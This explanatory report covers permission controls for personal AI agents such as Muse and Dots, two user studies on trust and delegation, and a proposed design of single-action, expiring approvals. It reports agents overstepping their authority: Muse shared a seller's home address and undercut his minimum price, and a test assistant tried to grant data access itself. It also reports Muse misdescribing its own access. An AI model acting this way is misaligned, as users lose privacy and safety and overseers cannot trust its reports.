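Muse and Dots let users set different permissions for different tasks. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) lists Muse's controls, and Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* describes its default settings. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) explains the rules users can write for Dots, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes OpenAI's help pages.

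| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Reading without acting | Users can let it read email but not send any | Research that a dot starts by itself is always read-only |
| Acting without asking | Asks before some actions by default; users can choose "always ask", or allow some tasks for a set time | Custom Rules list what a dot may do alone, what needs approval and what it may never do |
| Purchases | Approval every time | Approval every time, by face or fingerprint in ChatGPT Wallet |
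| Disconnecting an app | Possible at any time | Stops new access but keeps what the dot has already saved |
| Memory | Users can view, edit and delete it | Users could only delete everything, as of 30 September |

Some useful limits are still missing. Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up* reports that OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance, but did not offer these options when it launched the payment feature in November. Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Dots would not accept read-only access to cloud storage. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, conceded that the company needs to build much finer controls.

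An old permission can also come to cover more than the user had in mind when granting it. Dots share their app permissions with ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tools. If someone connected a calendar to ChatGPT last spring to ask an occasional question, any dot they create now also has access to it and may read it without being asked anything.

### Twenty students and five tasks

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) tested a version of OpenClaw with fewer safeguards at Virginia Tech. It sent emails and wrote files without first showing them to the user. They wanted to know whether people have one level of trust in such an agent or a different level for each task.

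They recruited 20 computer science undergraduates, all of whom had used ChatGPT but none of whom had used OpenClaw. Each student gave the agent five tasks, always in the same order:

- find a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed documents
- write and send an email asking a professor to clarify something
- compare three internship offers and recommend one
- plan a two-day schedule
- identify the final version of an assignment and check that nothing was missing

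The documents were invented and the email went to a test account. After each task, the students gave seven ratings from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages. "Foreseeable" means how well they understood beforehand what the agent would do.

| Task | Success | Trust | Needed supervision | Useful | Foreseeable | Should ask first | Want to check result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.05 | 4.30 | 4.00 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
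| Send email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.45 | 3.20 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.10 | 4.35 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 3.75 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.35 | 4.25 | 3.70 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

Trust was lowest for the email, and significantly lower than for every other task except the schedule. Participants also wanted to be asked first significantly more for the email than for any of the other four tasks. Ratings for supervision, foreseeability and checking did not differ significantly between tasks.

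The researchers had classed the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong file for a grade. Yet the students wanted to be asked about it least. The researchers conclude that high stakes alone don't make people want to approve an action, and that the students probably wanted to approve the email because nobody could take it back and someone else would see it.

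The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also classed the assignment check as irreversible, when only handing in the file was. The agent just named a file, which the student could open and check. A simpler reading is that people want to be asked when the agent is about to commit them to something, and are much less concerned when it gives them advice, however important the subject.

### Regret without a mistake

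Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction to the email "delegation regret", in which users accept that the agent did the job competently but object that it acted without permission. This differs from the usual loss of trust after an error and needs a different remedy, because a better-written email would not satisfy someone who objects that it was sent before they saw it.

The email is an awkward example, however, because the task was to send one. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send it, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review the text, in case they wanted to add or omit context. That complaint is reasonable, since asking for an email to a professor does not mean approving every word of it. But it is partly about the content, and the email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some of the lack of trust may reflect ordinary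 doubts about quality.

When OpenClaw made a schedule, eight of the 20 students were surprised to find that it had also saved a file in their folder. The schedule was useful and the file did no harm, but they minded that the agent hadn't mentioned the file. A line in an activity log would probably have been enough.

All 20 students named the missing confirmation as a problem with the email. But the researchers had asked them for the most confusing or risky part of each task, which encourages people to find fault, so the answers show which risk the students noticed, not how much it bothered them.

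The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The sample was small, and everyone in it studied the same subject at the same university. Each rating came from a single question. Only one task involved sending anything, so the study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from the effects of being seen by others or the awkwardness of writing to a professor. The email always came second, when the agent was still new to the students. No group used a version of OpenClaw that showed students the email before sending it, which would have been the most direct test of whether a preview removes the regret.

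Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical users to be more cautious than these students. That may be right, but people who don't know what an agent can do with an account may not think to object until the agent has acted.

### What trust ratings miss

In the Virginia Tech study, average trust was 0.70 lower for the email than for the assignment check, while the wish to be asked was 2.25 higher. The question about being asked evidently measures something that the trust question mostly does not. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports a similar gap when people repeatedly made the same kind of choice.

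The 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students in Milan, each worked through seven short videos. For each one, they answered a question about the video, saw an answer presented as coming from an AI model, and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. They then chose how they would summarise a similar video: without AI, using AI and checking the result, or delegating the task fully.

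Trust strongly predicted these choices. When someone's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing to hand over more control were about 15 times higher. But high trust usually did not mean handing over everything. Participants rated their trust at 3 or 4 in 217 of the 392 trials, and in 79 percent of those they still chose to check the result or do without AI. Even at the maximum rating, 37 of the 64 choices were to check the result.

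Participants also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, though their trust showed no such trend. The odds of handing over more control rose by about 22 percent with each task, or slightly more than threefold from the first task to the seventh. If participants had just learned that the AI was good, their trust should have risen too, so tiredness or familiarity seems a likelier cause. The estimate is imprecise, and the true rise per task could be as small as 2 percent.

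These were statements about a future task and had no consequences. Chiatti and colleagues therefore want to record what people actually hand over, what they inspect and when they take back control, but they have not yet built the system to do this. For a company that makes a personal agent, such records would be more informative than a satisfaction survey, because a user might go from editing half of the agent's drafts to sending them all unread without ever changing the trust rating they give it.

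### Which actions should wait for approval

The rule given earlier for deciding when a check is worthwhile also explains why reversibility matters. Suppose a user can either approve each of an agent's actions beforehand or review the results that evening. Catching an error beforehand avoids the whole loss, while catching it in the evening still leaves the user with the loss involved in undoing it, u. If both checks take the same time and catch the same share of errors, d, and the chance of an error is p, approving actions beforehand saves an extra p × d × u per action on average.

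Suppose an agent gets one calendar entry in 50 wrong, and the user needs two minutes to correct each wrong entry in the evening. If the user catches every error whether or not the agent asks first, asking saves an average of 2.4 seconds per entry, which is hardly worth an interruption. If the agent also gets one email in 50 wrong, and the user inevitably needs 100 minutes to apologize and explain each wrong email once it has been sent, asking first saves an average of two minutes per email.

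Whether other people can see an agent's action matters partly because they may respond before the user has checked it, which makes the action harder to undo. A wrong calendar entry does no harm until the appointment, but if the agent sends someone a wrong address, that person may already be on the way there when the user notices.

This is a reason to ask before sending some messages, but not all. Embiricos said OpenAI had faced criticism for cautious early settings that made Dots constantly ask for permission. The students objected to one email sent without their seeing it, but people who use an agent every day may face dozens of requests, and approval fatigue then makes each request less useful. In a December post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), OpenAI wrote that Dots had become less likely to ask for permission a user had already given. Whether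 that is an improvement depends on how the software determines what the earlier permission covered.

### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse, Meta's AI agent, handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says that Muse struck a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address without his knowledge. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, drawing on Robb's screenshots, adds that the asking price was 15 Canadian dollars and that the buyer arrived at about 9.15 p.m. At 9.27 the buyer got an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", though Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9.38 and gave Robb a bad rating.

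Robb later learned that Muse could share his pickup address because he had granted it "always allow" permissions when he first connected it to his Marketplace profile, which contained the address. He had assumed Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer.

Most of what is known comes from Robb, and the screenshots don't show why the agent acted as it did. But his explanation fits how such permissions work. Letting an agent read a seller's profile or answer buyers is harmless on its own, but an agent that can do both can send a stranger to the seller's home. Meta's rule that every purchase needs approval didn't help, because Robb was selling, and the risk was to his privacy and safety rather than his money.

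Robb then told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup. He had needed this condition earlier but thought of it only after the sale went wrong. Even so, Muse may not reliably follow such an instruction. While selling another item for him, it seemingly suggested that he would accept 100 dollars less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the error.

### Rebooking a trip with conditions

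A narrower permission starts from one task. Suppose a meeting in Lisbon overruns, and a traveller asks an agent to move their flight home from Thursday to Friday. They could set these conditions:

- The agent may read the booking confirmation and the calendar from Thursday to Saturday, but no other email.
- It may search for flights and compare them without asking.
- The change may cost no more than €150, including fees.
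- It must ask before it pays, gives up the old seat or writes to anyone.
- Its permission ends at 6 p.m., or as soon as the airline confirms the change.
- Separate software records what the agent read, what it proposed, what the traveller approved and what the airline confirmed.

The agent finds one flight for €120 that lands after midnight and another for €140 that lands in the afternoon. Both are within the budget, but the agent still has to ask the traveller before buying either. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends telling an agent explicitly that a budget limits spending and does not authorise a purchase. The traveller chooses the afternoon flight.

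That approval should cover only this one change. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, explains how authority for a single action can work. His team had tested an assistant meant to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that the person in charge was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself.

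In Vuppala's design, an approval names the agent, the user's account, the thing to act on and one permitted action. It expires if nobody uses it, and the system that receives the request accepts each approval only once. That system also refuses any request that doesn't match the approval, however good the agent's reasons seem. The traveller's agent therefore can't switch to a different flight after getting approval. If the airline takes the payment but its reply gets lost, the agent can safely try again, because the airline will recognise the request and return the first booking instead of selling a second ticket.

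The fare might rise from €140 to €148 while the traveller is deciding. The traveller could approve this flight at any price up to €150 so that the agent doesn't have to ask again. The agent would still need new approval for a flight at a different time, even a cheaper one.

Current products can't enforce all of this. A €150 limit on a payment card would hold whatever the agent did, but a limit written in the agent's instructions might not. The airline also has to accept purchases by agents, and Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Delta and United ban such purchases. With those airlines, the agent could find the flight and the traveller could pay, which would be almost as convenient.

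The record should come from somewhere other than the agent's own account. Meta advises users to ask Muse what it has access to. But NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that when the journalist Jason Aten asked Muse how it had obtained the content of his messages, it replied that it was syncing notifications from his device. Meta denied that Muse could have read the messages without his permission, and a Meta executive said Muse's explanation was inaccurate. Whoever is right about the access, a user can't settle this by asking the agent. A better place to look is the full record that Meta says Muse keeps of its actions and of the permissions a user has approved.

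### Why broad access wins anyway

The traveller could have skipped all six conditions by clicking "always allow" for their email and airline account, which takes a few seconds and also works for the next trip. But that permission is much harder to judge, because the traveller would have to consider every message in the mailbox, every future request and every way the agent might combine them. To approve a single action, they only have to decide whether they want this flight at this price.

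The number of routes by which an agent could move information grows faster than the number of permissions it has. An agent that can read from six apps and send or post through four has ten permissions but 24 routes. Connecting a seventh app to read from adds four more routes, though the user grants only one more permission. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* gives the example of a company that lets an agent read customer records and write to a marketing system. The agent then uses the customers' data in a way nobody agreed to.

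Revoking an agent's permission doesn't fully undo the effects of giving it broad access. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto quoted in the Los Angeles Times, points out that an agent with access to a credit card account can read the whole transaction history within seconds, and the user can't take that back. ITPro adds that an agent's credentials may stay valid for hours after someone withdraws its permission. Letting a permission expire automatically doesn't take back data the agent has already read either, but a narrow permission exposes less data.

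### Can users write good conditions?

The main difficulty, as Robb's case shows, is that people can't foresee everything an agent might do. Defaults based on reversibility help because users don't need to predict the particular action. For example, an agent could be required to ask before it gives personal details to someone new or makes a promise on the user's behalf. That rule would have covered the address and the pickup without anyone foreseeing the keyboard sale, and Muse could have told the buyer that the keyboard was still available.

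Such a default relies on software to recognise which messages reveal or promise something. Muse's standard setting already lets Meta's AI decide which actions are low-risk. Dots have a separate check before they act, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), but a check can misclassify an action too. Users who want more certainty can restrict what the agent can reach. Engadget mentions people who set up a separate Gmail account for their agent, so it can use email without access to their main inbox.

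Previews help users catch some of the harmful combinations because they show the result rather than the permissions behind it. Robb might not have worked out what "always allow" implied, but he would probably have recognised his own address in a draft message. Most people can also judge an email more easily than the commands a coding agent proposes. Fifteen of the 20 Virginia Tech students asked for better previews. Pochampally and colleagues note that previews slow the agent down and may be impossible for long tasks, where each step depends on the result of the one before.

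An undo period can replace some approvals. If an agent holds each email for ten minutes before sending it, the user can stop a bad one without approving every good one. This works well when the user is at their desk but not when they are asleep, and agents that work around the clock are most useful when nobody is watching. For messages that aren't urgent, the delay could instead last until the user next opens the app. For the trip, the agent could prefer a fare that the traveller can cancel free for a day, and pay for it without waiting for approval.

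Writing conditions also takes effort. If rebooking the flight by hand takes ten minutes and setting six conditions takes five, the agent saves at most five minutes. Pochampally and colleagues warn that people who face too many options may settle for settings that are far too loose or too strict. The traveller could avoid repeating much of the work by saving the six conditions as a template for trips and changing only the dates and the price.

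An agent could also infer conditions from past choices, as Pochampally and colleagues suggest. But most approvals are of routine actions, so a program can predict them well and still miss every draft the user would have stopped. Past choices are also a poor guide to unfamiliar cases. Someone who has approved ten purchases of about €20 has not shown whether they would approve one of €500.

Conditions that an agent infers from a user's decisions are safer if the agent applies new restrictions immediately but asks the user before adding permissions. When a user repeatedly stops an agent from doing something, it can start asking before similar actions straight away, since a mistake would only lead to an extra question. If the user repeatedly approves something, the agent could propose a standing permission with a limit and an end date, and keep asking until the user accepts it.
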